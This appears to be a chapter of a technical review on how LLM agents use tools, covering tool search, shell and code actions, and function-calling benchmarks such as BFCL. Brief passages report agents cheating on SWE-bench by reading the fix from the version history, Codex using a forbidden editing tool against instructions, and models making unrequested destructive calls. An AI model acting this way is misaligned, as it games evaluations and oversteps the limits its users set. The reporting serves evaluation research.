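### Tool search in newer models

Providers have since built tool search into their products. In the version Anthropic released in November 2025, the developer still supplies every description but marks most for deferred loading, which keeps them out of the model's context. Claude starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens and loads three to five descriptions, about 3,000 tokens, when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, the context in use before any work began fell from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic advises developers to keep their three to five most-used tools always loaded.

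In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points, but it started with fewer errors. Search removed about half of Opus 4's errors and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's.

Anthropic's ready-made search matches keywords or text patterns, an approach that did badly for Gillespie and Perry. It probably works better here partly because Claude writes the query itself and can try again, whereas Gillespie and Perry searched once with the user's words. Keyword matching also makes the wording of descriptions more important. Claude is much more likely to find `search_customer_orders`, described in a full sentence, than `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query".

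Other tests with recent models found savings but no gain in accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that tool search cut token use by 47% on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, with the same accuracy as when every tool was in context. Partee and colleagues compared a fixed list of 100 tools with a search over the same 100, on office jobs using services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 276 of 327 runs with search and 273 with the list. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the list.

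These results don't necessarily conflict with Gillespie and Perry's. Their models had one chance to choose a tool, while an agent that calls the wrong one sees the result and can try another. Their largest collection was also nearly six times the size of Arcade's list.

Tool search cuts costs by less than it cuts input tokens, because providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for input that repeats from one request to the next, as a fixed tool list does. In Arcade's test, search cut input tokens by 17% for Luna and 40% for Sonnet 5, but costs fell by only 5.5% and 21.8%. Luna's cost saving was small enough to be chance. Part of Sonnet's came from Arcade's search system also keeping very long tool results out of the conversation.

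Arcade sells this system, and its headline claim, that an agent can have all 8,200 tools for less than the price of 100, goes beyond what was tested. In 304 of 327 runs with Luna, the agent's first search returned every tool the job required, but it was searching only 100 tools. On ToolRet, a public test with 44,453 tools, Arcade's system did clearly better than keyword search, but its first ten results included every tool needed for only 45.2% of queries, compared with 28.8% for keyword search.

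The misses in the Luna runs again came more from the agent than from the ranking. The first searches left out 24 required tools, mostly because the agent hadn't asked for the step that needed the tool. Partee and colleagues attribute one of the misses to the ranking.

### How many tools to show

Vendors disagree about when a list of tools is long enough to need search. Microsoft recommends search above 10 to 15 tools, while according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get worse at 30 to 50. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. Each search takes an extra turn, so on short lookups with 8 to 37 tools available, search increased input by 22%.

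Developers who add a tool search have to decide how many results to show the model. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program trained to choose the length of the list for each query. The program earned a higher reward for including the right tool in a shorter list, because a longer list is more likely to contain it by chance (with probability K/N for K tools picked at random from N). With 370 tools and keyword search, its lists averaged 7.4 tools and contained the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50.

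Short lists also made the model's choice easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists of varying length and 87.1% of the time from lists of exactly five. But a list can be too short to include the right tool. With embeddings on the same 370 tools, the program showed 1.4 tools on average and included the right one 85.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for lists of five. Because a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list, a list that is slightly too long is usually safer than one that is slightly too short.

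Kher and colleagues improved the shortlist by using records of what agents did before, which tool descriptions don't contain. Their system, TRACER, stores the sequences of tool calls from past successful runs. At each step it finds the runs that began with the same calls, looks at which tools came next, and favours those from runs whose conversations resemble the current one. For instance, after an agent has identified a shop customer and opened an order, only a few next steps are common.

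GPT-5.4 picked the right next tool 61.9% of the time when shown 5 of the 128 tools, compared with 57.2% when shown all of them. When a customer wanted a prepaid return label, GPT-5.4 with the full list tried to start a return. TRACER left the tool for starting returns off the list, and the model called `get_return_label` instead.

Over whole tasks, the gain depended on the model. GPT-5.4 succeeded 58.3% of the time with about 30 tools in view and 58.2% with all 128, and it usually did slightly worse with shorter lists. GPT-5.4-mini gained 13.7 to 15.2 points, whatever the length of the list. An early wrong call can put the agent in a sequence that no past run contains. TRACER then falls back on matching descriptions, which works much less well. It has the same problem with a new collection of tools, which has no past runs to learn from.

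## The command line and code as general-purpose tools

Tool search keeps a large collection of tools out of the model's context, but a developer still has to build those tools. The developer can instead give the agent a single tool that runs whatever commands the model writes. If a service has an API, the agent can then call any endpoint directly, without a wrapper for each one. This works very well with recent models, though some of the best-known comparisons are with poor tools.

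### What a shell gives a model

Bash is the usual shell, or command line, on Linux. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes a minimal shell agent whose first message contains only the instructions and the task. The model then issues one Bash command at a time, and the software adds the output and any error message to the conversation. Documents and other tools stay outside the context, as files and programs the agent can open when needed.

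Shell commands can pass their output to one another. If the invoicing service in the earlier example has an API, this line counts the unpaid invoices (`$API` stands for the service's address):

`curl -s "$API/invoices?status=unpaid" | jq length`

The first program fetches the list and the second counts it. The list never passes through the model, so 5,000 invoices take up no more context than five. In CRMArena, by contrast, the model had to copy lists from one function call into the next.

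Files can also serve as memory. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at ServiceNow let a shell agent keep notes from one task to the next. The success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.8 points on the three platforms they tested, and the cost per task fell by 43.7% on one of them. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as a setting called `so_required` that does the opposite of what its name suggests.

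Ordinary programs report errors in words, which a model can act on. In one ServiceNow task, a shell agent had to order an iPad from a company catalogue. Its first attempts failed because the shell misinterpreted the quotation marks in its request, and others failed because they went to addresses that didn't exist. The agent wrote the request to a temporary file, tried more addresses and completed the order.

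Models have also seen far more code in training than tool calls in any particular JSON format. For this reason, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that agents should write their actions as Python code. Their method, CodeAct, is the starting point for programmatic tool calling.

### Calling tools from a script

Programmatic tool calling works with the same tools as JSON calls, but changes how the model requests them:

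1. Software turns each tool description into a Python function with the same name and arguments, and shows the model these functions.
2. The model writes a script that calls them.
3. Software runs the script. When the script calls a function, the call goes to the real tool and the result comes back to the script.
4. The model receives whatever the script prints, or the error message if it crashes.

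For the unpaid invoices, the script could be:

```
for invoice in find_unpaid_invoices("2026-11-23", "2026-11-29"):
    if not invoice["disputed"]:
        send_payment_reminder(invoice["number"])
```

With JSON calls, two invoices took three calls and two hundred would take 201, while the script stays the same length. If the list shows which bills are in dispute, the script can also skip them, which neither function does by itself. But if the model gets the dates wrong, the script sends all the wrong reminders before the model sees any result.

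Wang and colleagues tested CodeAct on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as travel planning and finance. They gave 17 models the same tools in three formats: Python code, JSON and plain text. Code was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Code, % solved | JSON, % solved | Text, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
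| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (June 2023) | 51.2 | 26.8 | 20.7 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The newer GPT-4 also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Wang and colleagues report that the advantage of code grows with the model's ability. This holds between the best models and the weakest, which solved almost nothing in any format. The trend is less clear for the models in between, since GPT-3.5-turbo gained 24 points from using code instead of JSON and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 11.

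### JSON against code in newer models

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues at the consultancy PwC repeated the comparison with 14 newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used 309 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model requests the right function with the right arguments. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

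| Models | JSON, % correct | Code, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 81.0 | 57.4 |
| The other eleven | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| All fourteen | 78.6 | 77.0 |

The three models in the first row each lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. The prompt had told them to use real line breaks. Patel and colleagues conclude that whether code works depends on a model's generation, but GPT-5.4-mini makes this mistake, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, released seven months earlier, don't. The models also had to put the script inside a quoted shell command, where line breaks are easy to get wrong. They might have done better if they could have saved the script to a file, as the agent did with its iPad order.

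Most of the eleven gains are small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions are GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which each gained 10.6 points. But both had started low. With JSON, Sol scored 72.2%, nearly ten points below GPT-4o.

A more serious limitation is that each function in this test only returned its own arguments, so the test measures whether a model writes the right call, not whether it can use the result. One question asks for the circumference of a circle, then for the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. The script called the circumference function, ignored what it returned, and calculated the number itself with Python's value of pi. An agent that needs a customer's email address can't calculate it and has to use what the function returns.

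Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests of 31 to 52 questions. In one, the model had to make many independent calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call on questions that needed up to 70, but it failed every question that needed 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 calls with either method.

Another test added irrelevant tools until there were 128. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average with JSON and rose by 5.5 with code. But code had started much lower, at about 73% against 84% for JSON. It was still behind with 128 tools, at about 78% against 81%, so the changes alone make it look more robust than it was.

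### The terminal against MCP tools and browsers

Bechard and colleagues' main experiment used 729 tasks on three business platforms. ServiceNow manages IT support, GitLab hosts code, and ERPNext handles records such as invoices and sales orders. They ran each of four models in three kinds of agent. One had tools from an MCP server for the platform, one controlled a browser, and one had only a terminal, from which it could send requests to the platform's API. No agent received the platform's documentation. After each run, a program checked the platform's state or the agent's answer.

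| Model | MCP tools, % solved | Browser, % solved | Terminal, % solved | Cost per task (MCP / browser / terminal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9 | 72.2 | 72.7 | $0.51 / $3.29 / $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 79.9 | 78.7 | $0.58 / $3.97 / $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 | $0.23 / $0.43 / $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 | $0.11 / $0.69 / $0.09 |

The terminal agents solved about twice as many tasks as the agents with MCP tools. They did about as well as the browser agents, and clearly better when the model was Gemini, and they cost between an eighth and half as much.

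The agents with MCP tools often failed because they had no tool for the job. In the iPad task, the agent found the iPad in the catalogue but had no way to order it, so it opened a support ticket instead. The researchers had deliberately used popular open-source MCP servers without modifying them. The ServiceNow server had no tools for ordering from the catalogue, opening particular pages or reading charts, and those tasks made up more than half of the ServiceNow test.

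They therefore also scored the agents on the 444 tasks of a kind that all three could do. The gap between the terminal and MCP tools shrank by about half, from 35–40 points to 15–22. The next table shows the range of scores across the four models on each platform.

| Platform | MCP tools available | All tasks: MCP, then terminal, % | Tasks all three could do: MCP, then terminal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
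| ServiceNow | 93 | 12–19, 74–79 | 24–39, 76–87 |
| GitLab | 107 | 45–49, 71–80 | 67–71, 74–83 |
| ERPNext | 7 | 56–69, 68–77 | 58–72, 66–76 |

About 70% of the remaining gap comes from ServiceNow, which supplied only 27% of these tasks. Bechard and colleagues explain that an existing tool can still be too narrow. For example, a `create_incident` tool may accept only a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens, so the agent can't complete a task that needs one of the others.

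The MCP agents did best on ERPNext, where they had the fewest tools. The seven tools could perform generic operations on any type of record. On the tasks that all three kinds of agent could do, each model scored only 3 to 8 points lower with these tools than with a terminal. This suggests that the MCP agents lost mainly because their tools had poor coverage, and that structured calls were not much of a handicap. It doesn't prove that fewer tools are better, because ERPNext also had different tasks.

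Bechard and colleagues argue that the limitation is structural, because any fixed tool is a rigid layer over an API that the terminal agent can use directly. Their experiment can't settle that, because they didn't try to build good tools. Salesforce did in its follow-up to CRMArena, and success rose from 33% to about 91% on the tasks the tools covered. Bechard and colleagues also work for a company that sells one of the three platforms, and they built the terminal agent themselves. They ran each combination once and estimated a standard error of about 1.5 points for the full set of tasks. The gap with MCP tools is much larger than that, but the terminal and the browser performed about equally for three of the four models.

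### What the terminal can't reach

Some operations work only through the browser. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a reply that it had succeeded, but nothing had changed, because the feature depends on a browser session. The browser agent completed the task in two steps. The terminal agent also couldn't read values off a chart, so it recalculated them from the underlying tables, and its rounding sometimes differed from the chart's.

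On ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 52 that the terminal agent failed. Choosing the right agent for each task would have solved about 89%. When Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both tools, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.4% of all tasks, up from 78.7% with the terminal alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve, and its cost rose from $0.56 to $1.94 per task. On ServiceNow, Sonnet used the browser for 82% of its calls, although the prompt had told it to prefer the terminal for working with data. It sometimes used 30 to 50 browser calls to set a filter that the terminal agent could set in a few.

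Official documentation made little difference to the terminal agents overall. It lowered Sonnet's success rate on ServiceNow by 6.3 points, because the agent spent much of its budget reading pages written for people who click through menus. It raised Sonnet's success rate by 4.7 points on ERPNext, where each documentation page describes one type of record and its fields.

### The same agents with different tools

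The MCP servers in the ServiceNow study were weak opponents. Commercial coding agents have much better tools, which their makers have refined for years. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, took two of these agents and removed tools from them. One was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other was Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each ran in three versions:

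- with all its normal tools
- with a shell and tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing them
- with a single tool, `execute_code`, that runs Python and Bash and remembers variables between calls

The experiment used 93 tasks that involve computing something, such as processing a data set, and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench, with three attempts at each. The versions differed in cost, but their success rates were nearly the same. The single-tool version was always within three percentage points of its cheapest alternative, and chance could explain every difference in success rate.

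| Work | Agent | Cost with `execute_code` alone, against the cheaper of the other two | Change in success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computing | Codex | −6.7% (could be chance) | +2.5 |
| Bug fixing | Claude Code | +14.4% (could be chance) | −1.7 |
| Bug fixing | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

Codex saved money on bug fixing because one script replaced several calls. It made 17.1 tool calls per run with `execute_code`, against 22.9 with its normal tools. The scripts also printed less, while a broad search with the normal tools could return more than 40,000 characters for the model to read. Claude Code didn't combine calls, and without an editing tool it had to write a Python script for every change to a file, which raised its output by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from bugs it failed to fix. On the bugs that all three versions usually fixed, the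 cost difference fell to 4.1%.

The saving came from putting several operations into one call. Removing tools alone didn't save money, since the shell version was the most expensive of the three for Codex on bug fixing.

Yang and colleagues couldn't turn off Codex's editing tool, so they told the model not to use it. In the runs they checked, the model still used it 7 times in the shell version and 4 times in the `execute_code` version, compared with 344 times when allowed. Both models are strong, so the experiment doesn't show how a weaker one would perform. It also measures average success, which can miss differences in repeatability. In the packaging experiment by Xu and colleagues, structured tools made success more repeatable even where the average stayed the same.

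### Coding with only a shell

The SWE-bench team reported in July 2025 that mini-swe-agent, their 100-line program, solved 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best model had reached 76.8% and the tenth-best 70.0% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Newer models have since scored higher. The agent is still only a loop and a shell, so nearly all of this progress must come from the models. According to SWE-bench's notes, however, early versions extracted commands from the model's text and later ones use tool calls, which complicates the comparison.

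Comparing the same model in simpler and richer agents is more useful. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results for older models. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus 2, an agent that has only a terminal, and Terminal-Bench lists results for Terminus 2 beside those of commercial agents. *SWE-Serve* (2026) makes the same comparison with mini-swe-agent, on 53 tasks about the software that runs AI models.

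| Test | Model | Shell-only agent, % | Model maker's own agent, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 78.2 | 83.4 |
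| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5 | 73.6 |
| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | 75.5 | 69.8 |

In 2025, a richer agent raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. For the strongest models of 2026, it changes scores by a few points in either direction. SWE-Serve is a small test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead there with mini-swe-agent is 3 runs out of 159. The two small GPT-5.4 models are the exception, gaining 12 and 15 points with Codex. Those gains can't be attributed to the tools alone, because Codex also differs from Terminus 2 in its prompts and in how it manages the conversation, and OpenAI may have trained these models to work with it.

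*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a harder version of the same kind of test, evaluated three models on its 642 tasks, running each in mini-swe-agent and two other coding agents, Pi and OpenCode. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by no more than two points across the three agents. Inkling, the weakest model, scored 84.1% in Pi, 89.9% in mini-swe-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

A shell can also let an agent cheat. SWE-bench uses real, public projects, so the version history on the machine may contain the actual fix. Yang and colleagues therefore deleted the history before every run. The Center for AI Safety discusses the same kind of exploit in mini-swe-agent and Terminus 2, which don't limit the commands an agent can run.

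Letting an agent run any command is a bigger worry in real use than in tests. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that commercial products invest heavily in things benchmarks don't reward, such as preventing destructive actions, recovering when the agent gets stuck and controlling costs. Much of what looks like overhead on SWE-bench serves those purposes. Bechard and colleagues recommend controlling a terminal agent through the platform's own permissions, since the agent can otherwise change any record it can reach. Fixed tools limit the damage an agent can do. The ERPNext server, for example, had no tool for deleting records, which made some tasks impossible, but a company might well prefer that.

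### A few general tools for several kinds of work

A shell can't do everything, so the practical alternative to a large set of tools is often a shell plus a few others. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their agent, OpenHands-Versa, a shell, Python, a file editor, a browser that shows the model screenshots as well as text, a web search tool and a viewer that converts PDFs, slides and other files to text. They compared it with agents designed for one kind of work.

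With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 51.2% of GAIA, a set of research questions, against 49.8% for the best specialist. On SWE-Bench Multimodal, a set of bugs in visual web software, it solved 34.4%, against 25.3% for the best specialist. On The Agent Company, a simulated office, it completed 33.1% of tasks in full, against 4.0% for OWL-roleplaying, an agent designed for questions like GAIA's.

Soni and colleagues conclude that specialist agents have no practical advantage. The direction of their result seems right, but part of OpenHands-Versa's lead comes from newer models. On the visual bugs, the best specialist used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that model, OpenHands-Versa solved 27.7%, which cuts its lead from nine points to about two. Soni and colleagues also ran each test only once because of cost.

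Their tests of individual tools show that a general agent can still need a task-specific tool. On a separate set of GAIA questions, the full agent solved 64.2%. Without the search tool it solved 46.7%, and the cost per question rose from $0.58 to $1.41. The agent could still open a search engine in its browser, but search engines often blocked it with CAPTCHAs, and it guessed at web addresses that didn't exist.

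### Two company tests that seem to disagree

Vercel, a web hosting company, had an internal agent called d0 that answered employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (Vercel, December 2025) describes replacing most of d0's tools with a shell. The old version had 17 tools, including ones for looking up tables, planning a query and checking its syntax. The post describes the new version as having a single tool, but the published code has two, one for running shell commands and another, `ExecuteSQL`, for querying the data.

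| | 17 tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The test had only five questions, so a single answer raised the success rate from 80% to 100%. The speed figures are more convincing, although some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The post reports an average of about 12 steps for the old agent, but one of its five runs took 100 steps, which would make the average at least 20.

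Ankur Goyal, of the software-testing company Braintrust, got what looks like the opposite result a month later in *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026). Goyal gave agents a collection of GitHub issues (problem reports) and proposed code changes, and asked questions such as how many open issues mention security. One agent queried the data with SQL, another had a shell and the same data as about 68,000 files, and the third had only basic tools for searching and reading those files.

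| Tools | Accuracy, % | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

These first results made the shell look worse than it was. Some shell commands timed out because the software checked all the files one by one. The agent hadn't been told how the files were laid out. Five of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous, and the scorer marked down some of the shell agent's correct results. Goyal reports that the gap narrowed significantly after engineers at Vercel and Braintrust fixed these problems, but gives no new figures.

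The two tests don't really conflict, because the winning agent in both could run SQL. At Vercel, the agent used the shell to search the company's existing, well-organised files, which defined each measure and explained how the tables fit together, before writing its query. The CRMArena agents that wrote invalid SOQL in 2024 lacked this kind of knowledge. Vercel warns that the approach would fail on badly documented data. At Braintrust, the shell agent had to count and match records across thousands of files, which is work a database would normally do.

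Goyal then gave one agent both the shell and the database. It ran a query, then searched the files to check the answer. It consistently reached 100% accuracy, while the agent with SQL alone occasionally made mistakes on repeated runs. Checking roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

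## What function-calling ability consists of

DeepSeek-R1's sharp drop in performance with CRMArena's functions suggested that calling functions is partly a separate ability from doing the job. Function calling consists of several skills, and a model can have some without the others. The table lists seven, each with a mistake that a model lacking that skill could make in the invoice example.

| Skill | Typical error | How to measure it |
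|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether any tool applies | A user asks what "overdue" means, and the model searches the invoices | Include requests that no tool fits, and count the calls |
| Choosing a tool | The user wants a list, and the model sends reminders | Offer several tools and count the correct choices |
| Filling in the arguments | The model gets the dates of "last week" wrong | Compare each value with an accepted answer |
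| Producing the format | The model writes `function_name` where the software expects `name` | Count the requests that the software can read |
| Carrying a result into the next call | The model sends a reminder for an invoice number that wasn't in the list | Set tasks in which the second call needs the first one's output |
| Recovering from errors | The service rejects "4471", and the model sends it again | Count separately the tasks solved after a failed call |
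| Stopping | The model reports success after one of the two reminders | Compare the calls made with the calls needed |

A success rate for whole tasks doesn't show which skill was missing. *PluginEval* (2026) therefore sorts failures into missed calls, needless calls and wrong arguments. Three human reviewers checked its judge's verdicts on 300 cases. They agreed with the judge on every missed or needless call, but each rejected 7% to 12% of the argument errors it reported. It is apparently easier to agree on whether a call should have happened than on whether its arguments were acceptable.

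### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

The standard test of these skills is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which supplied the questions for PwC's comparison of JSON and code. In a paper of the same name, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a scoring method that can cover thousands of functions. To score a single request, software parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and then compares the name, the arguments and their types with a reference answer.

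*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains how the first four question categories in the table differ, and *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) describes the others.

| Category | Tools offered | Calls needed | Main skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One | Filling in arguments |
| Multiple | Several | One | Choosing a tool |
| Parallel | One or more | Several, independent | Writing several calls at once |
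| Parallel multiple | Several | Several, independent | Choosing and writing several |
| Irrelevance | None that fits | None | Deciding whether any tool applies |
| Multi-turn | A simulated service | Several over a conversation | Carrying results forward |

The first four exist in a "live" version, with questions contributed by users, and a "non-live" version. A model passes an irrelevance question if it makes no call, so a model that fails to respond at all can do well on these questions, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* points out.

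The multi-turn part has 800 conversations, built from 200 scenarios with services such as a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. After each user message, the checker compares the state of the model's copy of the service with a reference copy. It also checks that the model has received all the results that the reference calls returned. The model must pass both checks on every turn.

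In a quarter of the conversations a necessary function is missing at one point, and in another quarter the user leaves out a necessary value. The current version, BFCL V4, also tests web search and memory. These make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn conversations make up 30%, and single-turn questions, including irrelevance, make up the remaining 30%. Most studies of small models report results on the single-turn questions.

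### What the leaderboard misses

BFCL's checker sometimes rejects correct answers. *Switchcraft* (2026) corrected cases in which the syntax-tree comparison had rejected valid calls with nested arguments. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 BFCL tasks that one model, MiniMax-M2.7, had attempted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, the checker failed 25, 20 of them for a mismatch in the final state. Some were real failures because the model had left out a required action. Others came from a difference in punctuation or in a part of the state unrelated to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues checked only one model's runs, and they had a reason to look for faults because they also built a rival test.

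A more basic problem is that the multi-turn test doesn't score whether a model asks for missing information. Suppose a user wants to buy shares but doesn't say in which company. Under BFCL's task definition, the model should ask, but *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found in the code that the checker skips that turn. Guessing a company therefore scores no worse there than asking. If the model asks again on the next turn, the scripted user doesn't answer and the whole conversation counts as failed.

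Liu and Han measured the decision by pairing each incomplete conversation with the complete one it came from. They checked the same point in both to see whether the model attempted a call that would change something, such as placing an order. The model should act in the complete version and hold back in the incomplete one, so a model that always acts or never acts averages 50%. The table covers 223 pairs.

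| Model | Official score on the incomplete conversations, % | Acts when the request is complete, % | Holds back when it isn't, % | Average of the last two, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
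| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first at deciding when to act but sixth on the official score. The top six models on this decision are within five points of each other and their margins of error overlap, so their order isn't firm. Only Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model, is clearly worse. But those six models differ by 26 points on the official score, so that score mostly reflects something other than knowing when to act.

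When Liu and Han added an instruction telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. Its decisions didn't measurably improve, because it acted more often in both versions of each conversation.

Extra calls also carry no penalty, as long as the final state is right. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran each of BFCL's 128 multi-turn functions to see what it changed, and marked 24 as destructive because they delete data, spend money or affect other people. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, and none includes a request for the user to confirm it. When the researchers rescored 11 open models and counted unrequested destructive calls as failures, the ranking hardly changed, but the leader lost 14.5 points. Their definition of destructive includes filing a support ticket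 and pressing a car's brake pedal, so not all of those calls would do harm.

Unnecessary calls accounted for 2% to 28% of the models' input tokens. Labels in the tool descriptions marking which functions are destructive had no measurable effect on any of the eight models tested with them.

### Small models on single calls

On single requests, small models now do about as well as much larger ones. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) compares native calling with its own prompt-based method, which presents the tools as ordinary instructions and has the model reason before each call. A separate small model makes the calls, so the main model's long answers never enter the small model's context. The table gives scores on the non-live questions.

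| Model and format | Simple, % | Multiple, % | Parallel, % | Parallel multiple, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary instructions | 96.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, native | 75.3 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, native | 72.6 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.2, native | 72.9 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, native | 66.4 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 40.0 |

Taheri and colleagues conclude that models call functions better when the task is framed as instruction following than when they use their native format. For Qwen3-4B on these questions, nearly all of the gain comes from the simple category, where the model has only one tool and every native run scored strangely low. A model that can pick the right tool from several and fill in its arguments should also manage with one, so the low scores probably come from those particular questions or from how the test handles native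 calls on them. In the other three categories, Qwen3-4B averages 93.5% with instructions and 93.0% natively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 94.0%.

The new method didn't always score higher. On the live questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.6% natively and 72.8% with the new method. Phi-4 Mini scored 62.5% with a standard prompt-based format and 44.3% with the new method. Half of each live average also comes from two categories that, judging by their percentages, may have only 16 and 24 questions.

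Reasoning before the call helped the smallest model most. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's live score from 22.9% to 57.7%, and Qwen3-4B's from 74.6% to 86.7%.

### A ladder of harder tasks

Small models score lower when one call depends on another than they do on single calls. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested this in *AgentFloor* with 30 tasks, five at each of six levels, with each level adding one new demand. Every task used the same eight tools, such as `search_records` and `compare_records`, on a small invented database. They tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, in 16,542 runs, all with native function calls.

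The last column of the table gives the smallest open model whose entire 95% confidence interval was above 80%.

| Level | Gemma 4 26B, % solved | GPT-5, % solved | Smallest reliable open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 100 | 80.0 | 4 billion parameters |
| One tool call | 100 | 97.8 | 3 billion parameters |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73.3 | 82.2 | None |
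| Choosing a path based on a result | 53.3 | 51.1 | None |
| Combining sources that conflict | 40.0 | 42.2 | None |
| Long plans with constraints to remember | 0 | 10.2 | None |

Gemma 4 26B, the best open model overall, solved 60.0% of all runs, and GPT-5 solved 59.6%. Running on a Mac, Gemma cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 per solved task. On the two-call level, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 84%, narrowly missing the threshold. But no open model reliably reached 60% on the three hardest levels.

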